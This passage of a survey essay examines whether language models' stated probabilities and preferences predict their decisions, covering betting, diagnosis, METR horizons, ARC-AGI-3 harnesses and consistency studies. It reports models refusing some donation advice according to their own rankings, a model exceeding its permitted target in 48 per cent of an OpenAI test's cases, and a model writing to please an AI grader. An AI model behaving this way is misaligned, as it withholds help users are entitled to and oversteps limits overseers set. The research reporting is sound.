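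Some of this disagreement comes from answers that vary between runs. If c is the share of runs in which a model chooses the safer gamble, and v is the share in which it prices the safer gamble higher, then

disagreement = c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × v.

If c is 80 per cent and v is 35 per cent, choices and prices disagree 59 per cent of the time. Even if we paired them in the most favourable way, they would still disagree 45 per cent of the time, which is the difference between c and v. In the experiment, more reasoning reduced this minimum only from 34.2 to 27.1 per cent. More than half of the overall drop in disagreement therefore came from steadier answers, and the conflict between choosing and pricing largely remained.

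When the models' choices disagreed with their prices, they usually chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher, as people do. The models rarely went wrong when one gamble was plainly better, so they could compare gambles in general. They may have asked for more than a gamble was worth to leave room for bargaining, but this would explain the result only if they raised the price more for the riskier gamble. A firm that used one model both to choose between sales leads and to value them could get advice that conflicts with the model's own valuations.

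### Does the stated probability explain the decision?

The treatment example assumed known utilities, but nobody knows what utilities a language model has, if any. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) derived two conditions that a rational agent must meet whatever its utilities are. The conditions also allow for partly random choices.

*Sufficiency* means that the probability an agent reports must reflect all the information about the illness that it uses to decide. Suppose a model reports a 30 per cent chance of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them turn out to be ill. It diagnoses illness in 20 patients, of whom 14 are ill, and rules it out in the other 80, of whom 16 are ill. An agent that believed every patient had the same 30 per cent chance could only have picked out a group in which 70 per cent are ill by luck. The model's decisions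 must therefore draw on information missing from its reports.

*Monotonicity* means that as the reported probability of illness rises, the agent must shift towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. A model that treats the patient at 30 per cent but waits at 60 per cent violates monotonicity.

If a model fails either condition, no agent in this broad class could hold the reported probabilities as its beliefs and act as the model does. Passing both is weaker evidence, because it shows only that some rational agent with those beliefs would act the same way. A model that skilfully misreported its beliefs could also pass.

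Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, which concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They used 200 cases for each task, with five repetitions. They asked for the probability of the condition and the decision in separate conversations, so that one answer could not influence the other. For the decision, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

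All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure how much information the reported probabilities left out, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the probability alone, then from both the probability and the decision. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of about 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama, though the margins of error were wide. The models did better on monotonicity. Nine combinations clearly met the condition, six were compatible with it, and one, Llama on fever, violated it.

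The sufficiency test assumes that the utility a model assigns to an action depends on whether the patient is ill and on nothing else about her. Suppose a model gives a child and an adult the same probability of infection but treats only the child, because it counts an untreated infection as worse for children. If children given that probability are in fact ill more often than adults given the same one, the test will wrongly indicate that the model has knowledge it didn't report, when it has only a preference. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour alone can't distinguish the two, and they count such cases as part of the model's beliefs.

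Any test of this kind compares a model with some ideal of rationality. Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that this is unavoidable, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein hold that a representation counts as a belief only if the model uses it, and the work Wilder co-authored with Yamin puts this condition in terms of behaviour.

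The probabilities that the strongest models state are a useful but incomplete guide to what they decide. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that models' stated probabilities measure the beliefs behind their actions fairly well, especially in highly capable models.

A model can base its decisions on probabilities that contradict one another. In the earlier example of the family quarrel, the overall chance had to equal a weighted average of the chances in the two possible cases. Yamin and colleagues checked the models' medical estimates against the same rule and usually found much larger errors than in a standard statistical model trained on the patient data. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

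### Updating a belief and betting on it

When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule determines how a coherent agent should revise its probability:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if ill) / P(evidence if well).

A 20 per cent chance of illness means odds of 1 to 4. If a test result is four times as likely in someone who is ill as in someone who is well, the odds become 4 to 4, a 50 per cent chance.

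Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They showed a model some of a person's measurements, such as blood glucose, and obtained its estimate of the probability that the person had diabetes. They then revealed the remaining measurements and obtained a new estimate. They also asked the model how likely the remaining measurements were in people with and without diabetes, and used its answers to calculate what the new estimate should have been.

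The average gap between the model's new probability and the calculated one reached 30 percentage points. In every model except GPT-4o, the probability given after all the measurements predicted the true diagnosis less accurately than the earlier one.

The method probably makes the models look worse than they are. The researchers took the probability of diabetes from a single token, T or F, after models had often refused to state a number. This measures how often the model would give each verdict, which can differ greatly from the probability it would state, as in GPT-4o's attempts at a 70-to-30 split. Some of the error may also come from the other estimates, since few people could say how likely a particular set of measurements is in someone with diabetes. But these measurement problems don't easily explain why the token probabilities became less accurate when the model had more information.

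In another experiment, Pal and colleagues asked models for the chance of future events and then had them bet on them. The questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting site. In the prompt, the researchers gave the market's probability, told the model how to value its winnings, and stressed that it should bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event a 70 per cent chance when the market's probability is 60 per cent should bet that the event will happen.

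The models bet on the side their stated beliefs favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so they understood the task. The wrong bets can't be justified by the fact that a forecaster could reasonably move towards the market's estimate after seeing it. If the forecaster's estimate is 70 per cent and the market's is 60, moving to 65 still favours the same side, and moving to 60 leaves no reason to bet.

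The models' bets were consistent with one another. When the researchers changed how a model should value its winnings, the direction of its bets stayed much the same, with a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.9. Something stable other than the model's reported belief was guiding the bets.

When a user disputes its answers, a model should defend those it is sure of more often than those it doubts. Pal and colleagues scored this from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model defends its answers more often the more confident it is. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four sets of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. Whether Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour fits its beliefs depends on which measure of confidence reflects those beliefs. On one set of factual questions, it scored −0.89 with confidence taken from token probabilities but 0.64 with confidence taken from repeated answers.

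These results look worse than those of Yamin and colleagues partly because the tests and models differ. A bet with a stated goal has a right direction, so the researchers can count every departure from it, whereas a diagnosis decision fails the conditions only if no set of utilities could explain it. Yamin and colleagues also tested GPT-5, which is newer than any of the GPT models that made the bets.

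### A preferred outcome as a reward

If fitted utilities are like human desires, a model should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Zhou and Ackerman, tested this with the seven models whose rankings had predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. The rankings covered lives saved in different countries and religions, animals saved, and political policies. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online account of the experiment, reports that the rankings repeated some of the disturbing patterns in earlier work, such as placing atheists and Muslims well above Christians.

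Each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other models compared the two entries in both orders without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

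The researchers also changed other parts of the prompt to check that the quality of the models' work on these tasks could vary. The table shows how often the judges preferred one entry to the other, excluding ties.

| Entry written with | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome as the reward | A low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| A plea for a strong effort | The same prompt without the plea | 76.8% |
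| The role of a "world-class" writer or translator | The role of a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome as the reward | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2 per cent is indistinguishable from an even split because its margin of error runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent. The plea for effort reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred outcome did so in none.

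The models weren't doing their best, since a plea improved their work. An agent that didn't mind effort would have done its best under both rewards, and its entries would have tied. Zhou and Ackerman also found that a highly ranked reward produced no better work than the ordinary prompt without the plea. Outcomes with higher utilities had no more effect than others, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives made no difference. Letting the models reason before they wrote the essays didn't help either.

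Perhaps the models didn't take the sponsor's promise seriously. The same promise led to worse work when the cause was harmful, which suggests that they did. However, the researchers had chosen harmful causes that developers probably train models to avoid. A model could write a weaker text just because the prompt mentions such a cause, as a mild form of refusal, without believing that anyone would fund the cause.

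The result doesn't prove that the rankings are meaningless, because a preference can be real without serving as an incentive. A translator may hope one charity wins a grant over another and still translate both applications equally well. Her preference would affect how she votes or where she donates, but not how she works. Most employers would want her to work this way, and a clinic would want the same from an assistant that writes letters for patients of every nationality.

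The experiment counts against the idea that the rankings are goals a model pursues whenever it can. This matters for the exchange rates between lives, which worried people partly because they seemed to reveal such goals. But the researchers could have missed a small effect, and they didn't test the most capable models of the time.

### Advice, refusals and persistence

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found behaviour that does follow models' preferences. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to know whether models might deliberately do badly on tasks whose results they disliked. Models could do this only if their preferences influenced their work. The researchers tested five leading models from two unnamed developers, with reasoning set to the lowest available level.

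Researchers showed each model every possible pair from a set of 72 entities, asked which it preferred, and ranked the entities by its answers. In separate conversations, they asked which of two entities a user should donate to. The rankings from these donation recommendations correlated with the preference rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations were still 0.80 to 0.91.

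The donation question is so close to the preference question that a high correlation is unsurprising. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the model to give its own view. Even so, someone who asks which charity to support may receive the model's preference as advice without learning that it has one.

Refusals are better evidence, because nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused more often to recommend a donation when the question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Three of the models also changed the reasons they gave. They called the donation a personal decision in 96 to 99 per cent of refusals for the entities ranked highest, compared with 51 to 61 per cent for those ranked lowest.

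The effect on the quality of the models' work was much weaker. Slama and colleagues had them answer questions about short texts and told them that correct answers would earn money for a given entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. The researchers found no effect of preference on longer tasks that the models carried out as agents. This agrees with the results on essays and translations, although the two teams used different models and measures of quality.

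By contrast, the later *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding about quality, because a model could write equally good essays for every cause and still give up sooner on difficult tasks for some of them.

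## Why does calling a model intelligent not tell us how well it decides?

"Intelligent" can mean good at reaching goals, quick to learn or skilled in many fields, and a model can be any of these and still decide badly. Some of the models that bet against their own estimates, or chose one gamble but put a higher price on another, do very well at mathematics and programming. More capable models did better on several of the tests described so far, so a user who hears that a model is intelligent has some reason to expect it to decide well.

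### What three definitions measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the broadest definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where π is the agent and the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate, such as mazes, games or markets. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so an environment that takes one more bit to describe counts half as much. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no program can find K for every environment.

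The agent with the highest possible score would always choose the action with the highest expected reward, so in the ideal case intelligence and the rational pursuit of a goal coincide. But the environment supplies the reward, and the formula doesn't measure whether the goal is worth pursuing. An agent rewarded for revealing patients' secrets can score as high as one rewarded for keeping them. Because the score is a sum over many environments, an agent that falls short of the ideal can also score well overall while deciding poorly in any one of them.

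In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argues that skill is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any skill with enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. A chess program that needed millions of games to become strong may beat a person who has played a hundred, but the person learns more efficiently. This definition concerns new problems, whereas the doctor's question about her patient's brother is an old one, and she needs to know whether the model weighs the familiar considerations properly.

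*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) measures progress towards artificial general intelligence by comparing models with a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed, and weights them equally. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 was strong in mathematics but scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so two models with the same total could differ greatly in what they can do. The list has no separate entry for stable preferences or for weighing moral reasons.

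### Clever people who reason badly

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has long argued that intelligence tests leave out much of what makes people good at deciding. He distinguishes the ability to carry out demanding reasoning from the tendency to notice when a question calls for it. An intelligence test mostly measures the ability, because people taking it know that they face a problem and should try hard to solve it. But nobody warns a doctor at work when the wording of a question is influencing her answer.

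In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Stanovich and Richard West compared students with higher and lower scores on university entrance tests. The higher-scoring students were about as prone as the others to many well-known biases, including framing effects and omission bias. They did better on some other tasks. For example, when repeatedly predicting which of two outcomes would occur, more of them chose the more probable outcome every time, which is the strategy that gets the most predictions right.

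Intelligence and rational thinking are still related. When Stanovich and his colleagues later built a comprehensive test of rational thinking, its scores correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability. The test therefore overlaps considerably with intelligence tests, but cognitive ability accounts for only about half of the variation in its scores (0.7² = 0.49), so an employer who picked people by intelligence alone would still hire some poor decision-makers.

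Models show a similar mixture. Those with mathematical training mostly choose the gamble with the higher average payout, yet some of the newest models still lean towards one moral verdict when a tester reverses the question. The parallel with people is limited, because a model's habits come from its training and not from a reluctance to think hard. But both people and models can do things when told to that they may not do unprompted.

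### The claim that human-level intelligence is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They start from Alan Turing's 1950 paper, which proposed that a machine passes for intelligent if people exchanging written messages with it can't tell it from a human. They argue that today's systems would satisfy Turing, because these systems can do many of the clever things people do and aren't confined to one kind of problem. They think a fair comparison doesn't demand perfection, since intelligent people also fail at many things. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" we now have "artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

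That conclusion is plausible if a generally intelligent system can still make the sorts of mistakes that people make, and test results published since then have strengthened it. But by that standard, calling a system generally intelligent doesn't tell us how many of those mistakes it makes, or whether it will give the same verdict tomorrow as it does today.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the comment, objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and argues that the larger problem is the question itself. The slip matters because people set very different standards for AGI. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs intelligence tests for AI, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Someone could accept that GPT-5 is generally intelligent in the comment's sense and still deny that it meets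 this standard, or point out that it scored only 57 per cent on the list of ten abilities.

Another objection is that we can't compare a person and a language model by their outputs alone, because our concept of intelligence comes from human minds, whose workings we only partly understand, whereas engineers built language models to predict tokens. This is a weak argument that models lack intelligence, since a training goal doesn't determine the mechanism a model acquires.

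The objection is stronger as a warning about what we can infer from a model's outputs. People who do well on one mental test will probably do well on others, so an examiner can infer a lot from a few tests. We can't assume the same correlations hold in a system with a different origin, and current models' abilities are in fact very uneven compared with people's.

A model that can find an inconsistency when shown two conflicting answers may still give both in separate conversations, because nothing in either conversation prompts it to look for the conflict. The best reason to link intelligence with good decisions, despite this, is that deciding well is itself a problem that an able system should be able to solve. A sufficiently intelligent model could detect that its advice changes with the wording and correct for that. The effects of reasoning on gambles support this view, as do most of its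 effects on value rankings.

### Half the time or four times in five

The most quoted measure of what models can do comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. It gives a model six attempts at each task, then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. We can write the curve as

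P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β),

where t is the human time, H is the 50 per cent time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives four successes in five. Both horizons describe how hard a task is for people and not how long the model works on it. The model usually finishes faster.

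In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80 per cent horizon was only a little over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. If we take 16 and 3 hours as exact, β is about 0.83, and the curve predicts at least 95 per cent success only on tasks of up to 27 minutes and at least 99 per cent only on tasks of up to 4 minutes.

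Those last two figures show how quickly the horizon shrinks, but they are not reliable estimates. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The curve is also least reliable at that end. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

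The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected in May that a graph based on only 50 per cent success does not address reliability at all. METR answers that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects higher levels of reliability to follow the same trend. If both horizons double every four months, the 80 per cent horizon would grow from 3 hours to 16 in less than ten months. On this view, the lack of reliability is temporary for the tasks METR tests, provided that the trend continues.

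The long horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and the best models now solve some of the hardest. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human task times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis.

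METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news outlet The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

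### Where no program can mark the answer

A longer time horizon is weak evidence of better judgement, because METR chose most of its tasks so that a program could score them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". METR also reports that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people assess the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

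The models did worse on the tasks in the November tests that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Grading arguments is closer to the doctor's question than any task in the original collection, because a model that advises her must tell good reasons from poor ones. It is also harder to mark fairly, because philosophers disagree about which arguments are good.

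In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam, a critic of predictions of very rapid progress, compares the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their staff use AI. Models handled much shorter tasks in this work than benchmark results suggest. The length of the real tasks at OpenAI that models could complete with 80 per cent success also grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. In real work, a model gets less complete instructions than in a benchmark, and people may not agree on whether it has done the job well. The same is true when someone asks a model for advice on a family conflict.

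### One model, two scores

A test result also depends on the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a human baseline, not just on the share of games it completes. The test follows Chollet's idea that intelligence shows in how efficiently a system learns something new.

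ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for the same model. With the standard software, used for every developer's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other version follows OpenAI's design for the model, preserving its hidden reasoning between requests and condensing the game record when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Software fitted to Astra |
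|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The software mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with the fitted software and reasoning switched off than with the standard software and maximum reasoning effort. The article also warns against a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from the standard software.

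Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had examined why Sol did so badly. It reports that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on those games.

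Strands Agents, which makes software of this kind, claims an even larger effect. It says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with its software, up from 30.16 per cent before. The figure needs independent confirmation because it comes from the seller.

Both of Astra's scores are valid. The standard software gives a like-for-like comparison between models. The fitted software is closer to how people use Astra, and it lets Astra remember earlier moves, as a human player would. With the fitted software and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of the levels, which is impressive. But that score measures the model and the software together. A clinic that changes how much of a conversation its assistant can remember would have to repeat its tests, because it has changed the system that makes the decisions.

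ARC Prize says it does not claim Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and a fixed goal, and a player learns for certain when a level is complete, whereas an adviser on medical confidentiality gets no such signal.

OpenAI evidently regards judgement as a separate matter too, because it built a test for one part of it. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reports that Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without the safeguards used in its products, and Astra in none. That is a large improvement in restraint by the company's own measure, but a model can stay within its permissions and still give poor advice.

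Users of a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, complained of a gap between its intelligence and its wisdom. thezvi's November 2026 review, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the model as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. In the reviewer's experience, it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to see what the user wanted, and tends to produce what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one blogger's verdict, supported by other users' reactions, not a controlled test.

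### Errors that recur and errors that vary

Even when measured with the same software, two models with the same success rate can be very different decision-makers. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and succeeded only sometimes at the rest. A user can learn to avoid the tasks it always fails, but where results vary, one success at a task doesn't guarantee another.

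Suppose two models answer the same set of yes-or-no questions and both are wrong 30 per cent of the time. The predictable model always gets the same 30 per cent of questions wrong and the rest right. The erratic model has a 30 per cent chance of error on every question. If we run each model several times and take the majority answer, the error rates are as follows.

| Independent runs | Predictable model | Erratic model |
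|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 22% |
| 11 | 30% | 8% |
| 101 | 30% | Below 0.01% |

Voting removes nearly all the erratic model's errors and none of the predictable model's.

The split of error into bias and variance puts a number on the difference. Count a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0, and let p be the chance of error on a question. Then

p = p² + p(1 − p),

where p² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) is the variance. For the predictable model, p is either 0 or 1, so the variance is zero and the whole error is bias. For the erratic model, the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, so variance makes up 70 per cent of the error.

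Hägele and colleagues call this share "error-incoherence". It is based on repeated answers to one question, so it is closer to inconsistency than to a clash between answers to different questions. Their main results use a logarithmic version, and two other versions, including the squared one, gave similar patterns.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. The variance share, which rose with longer reasoning as described earlier, was also higher in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, although both were about equally accurate. Question difficulty alone therefore does not explain the rise.

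When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, which lets a model think for longer, accuracy improved and the variance share fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. A long attempt may therefore be a sign that the model has become erratic, rather than the cause. Users could treat an unusually long attempt as a warning to run the question again.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Variance made up a smaller share of the remaining errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions its share stayed the same or grew, though that trend was noisy. In an artificial task, researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance, so they apparently learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

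In a survey in the same paper, separate groups of people ranked animals, famous people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and by coherence. The more intelligent one group thought something was, the less coherent another group judged it to be. This is evidence only about people's impressions, and a complex agent may look incoherent because observers don't understand what it is trying to do.

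A rising variance share can also mislead. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.04 and 0.06. The larger model has a quarter of the total error, yet its variance share is 60 per cent, up from 25. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have fewer errors and a higher variance share at once. A clinic would want the larger model, especially since voting could remove much of the remaining error. In a test with o4-mini, the researchers drew 320 answers to each science question and found that averaging several answers cut the variance in proportion to their number but left the bias unchanged. They note that averaging is impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

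They conclude that advanced AI systems on complex tasks are more likely to fail erratically than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. The measure does not fully support this, because it records whether an answer is correct, not what the system was trying to achieve. Suppose an agent competently carries out a harmful plan in one run out of five. With p = 0.2, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance 0.16, so the measure attributes 80 per cent of the error to variance, although the agent was pursuing a goal in every harmful run. Sol's oversteps in OpenAI's test may be of this kind, since a model that exceeds its permissions to finish a difficult task is still pursuing a goal.

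Hägele and colleagues also point out that their tasks had clear and well-chosen targets. If developers reward the wrong thing in training, a more capable model should learn it more exactly. Its errors would then be more consistent, and a vote would confirm them. Preference training carries this risk for the doctor's question because it rewards whatever raters favour.

Bias can be measured only against a target answer, so for open-ended safety questions the researchers could measure only how much a model's answers varied. Sonnet 4, for instance, gave a different response in nearly every run when asked about being disconnected. Someone testing the clinic's assistant can likewise measure how much its verdicts vary, but has to decide what the right verdict is before counting a consistent verdict as an error.

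## Is a consistent model therefore a reasonable one?

A developer can train a model to give steadier moral verdicts without first deciding which verdicts are right, so consistency is a convenient target. But a steadier model isn't necessarily a better judge. A good adviser sometimes has to change its verdict, for instance when a patient agrees to let her doctor share her information with her brother.

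### Rewarding good arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tested whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well. They trained a small version of Gemma 4 on dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. In each dilemma, two duties conflict. A logic program checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, which left 156 dilemmas.

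During training, the model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared every pair of answers in both orders and picked the better argued one. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training then made the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that won. Nobody told the model which duty should prevail, so the reward depended on how good an argument seemed to the model itself.

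The researchers then gave the model tests that it had not trained on.

| What the test measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two actions swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is hedged or indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever side tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
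| Model picks the right moral of a fable from five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more decisive and less affected by the order of the options, but it did no better on the other measures. It often sided with whoever described the family conflict, whether that was the brother or the patient. This is another kind of inconsistency, which the training did not fix.

Even the drop in sensitivity to order appeared only when the model gave verdicts. When the trained model compared arguments that people had written, its choice depended on their order in 38.5 per cent of pairs, up from 29.9 per cent before training.

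The style of the answers also changed, with "must" and "should" becoming more common and "because" and "even if" rarer. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict takes its premises from the nearest source, the user's prompt. They did not test this directly, but another of their results fits it. When they gave the original model four worked examples in its prompt instead of training it, its verdicts changed with the order only 2.1 per cent of the time, and it accepted the user's framing in 29 per cent of cases. However, the same examples made it side with the narrator less often, in 26.8 per cent of cases, so the faults don't all increase together.

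The study covers one small model, trained once in each set-up. The model also scored its own acceptance of framing. A larger Gemma model's scores also showed that acceptance had risen, although the two models often disagreed about individual replies. Choosing the moral of a fable is also quite different from advising a doctor. But the measures of order effects and of siding with the narrator needed no AI judge, and they are enough to show that a model can become steadier in one respect without judging better in another.

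### When a model checks its own work

Many systems have a model review its own output before anyone acts on it. For example, the clinic's assistant might draft a reply to the brother and then check it for breaches of confidence. The check is useful only if the assistant understands confidentiality the same way both times, but if that understanding is wrong, the assistant will approve its own mistake.

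*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measures consistency across the two roles in ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. In another, it gives an example of a concept, then judges whether the example is valid. The paper averages twelve such tests on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It compares each model's score with how often the model repeated medical mistakes from a collection that doctors had confirmed.

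The models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes. The fitted equation is

log-odds of repeating a mistake = constant + 1.116 × self-agreement − 1.732 × exam accuracy,

where exam accuracy is the model's score on ordinary medical questions. A model that scores 0.2 higher on self-agreement has odds of repeating a mistake that are e^(0.2 × 1.116), or about 1.25, times as high. If it would otherwise have repeated 40 per cent of the mistakes, it repeats about 45 per cent.

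Mancoridis and Hitzig counted mistakes in the models' answers, not mistakes that a review had failed to catch. Their study therefore did not measure whether a model misses mistakes when its reviewing matches its writing, though that is plausible. The link between consistency and mistakes also appears only when they compare different models. Within a single model, they found no clear increase in mistakes on the concepts it applied more consistently. The coefficient fell to 0.147, which is indistinguishable from zero.

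The study covered only ten models, so some other difference between them could explain the result. A model that approves of whatever it reads would score well on many tests of self-agreement, and the researchers acknowledge they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency. The link also weakened considerably when they left out one test, in which a model supports a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then reviews it. The study therefore doesn't show that consistency causes errors, but it gives the clinic a reason not to treat the assistant's approval of its own draft as a second opinion.

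### Context that changes the verdict

A model can also be too steady. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took 302 ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice, the survey by Scherrer and colleagues, and altered them in ways known to shift human judgement. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The altered versions spelled out the good that breaking a moral rule would do, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family.

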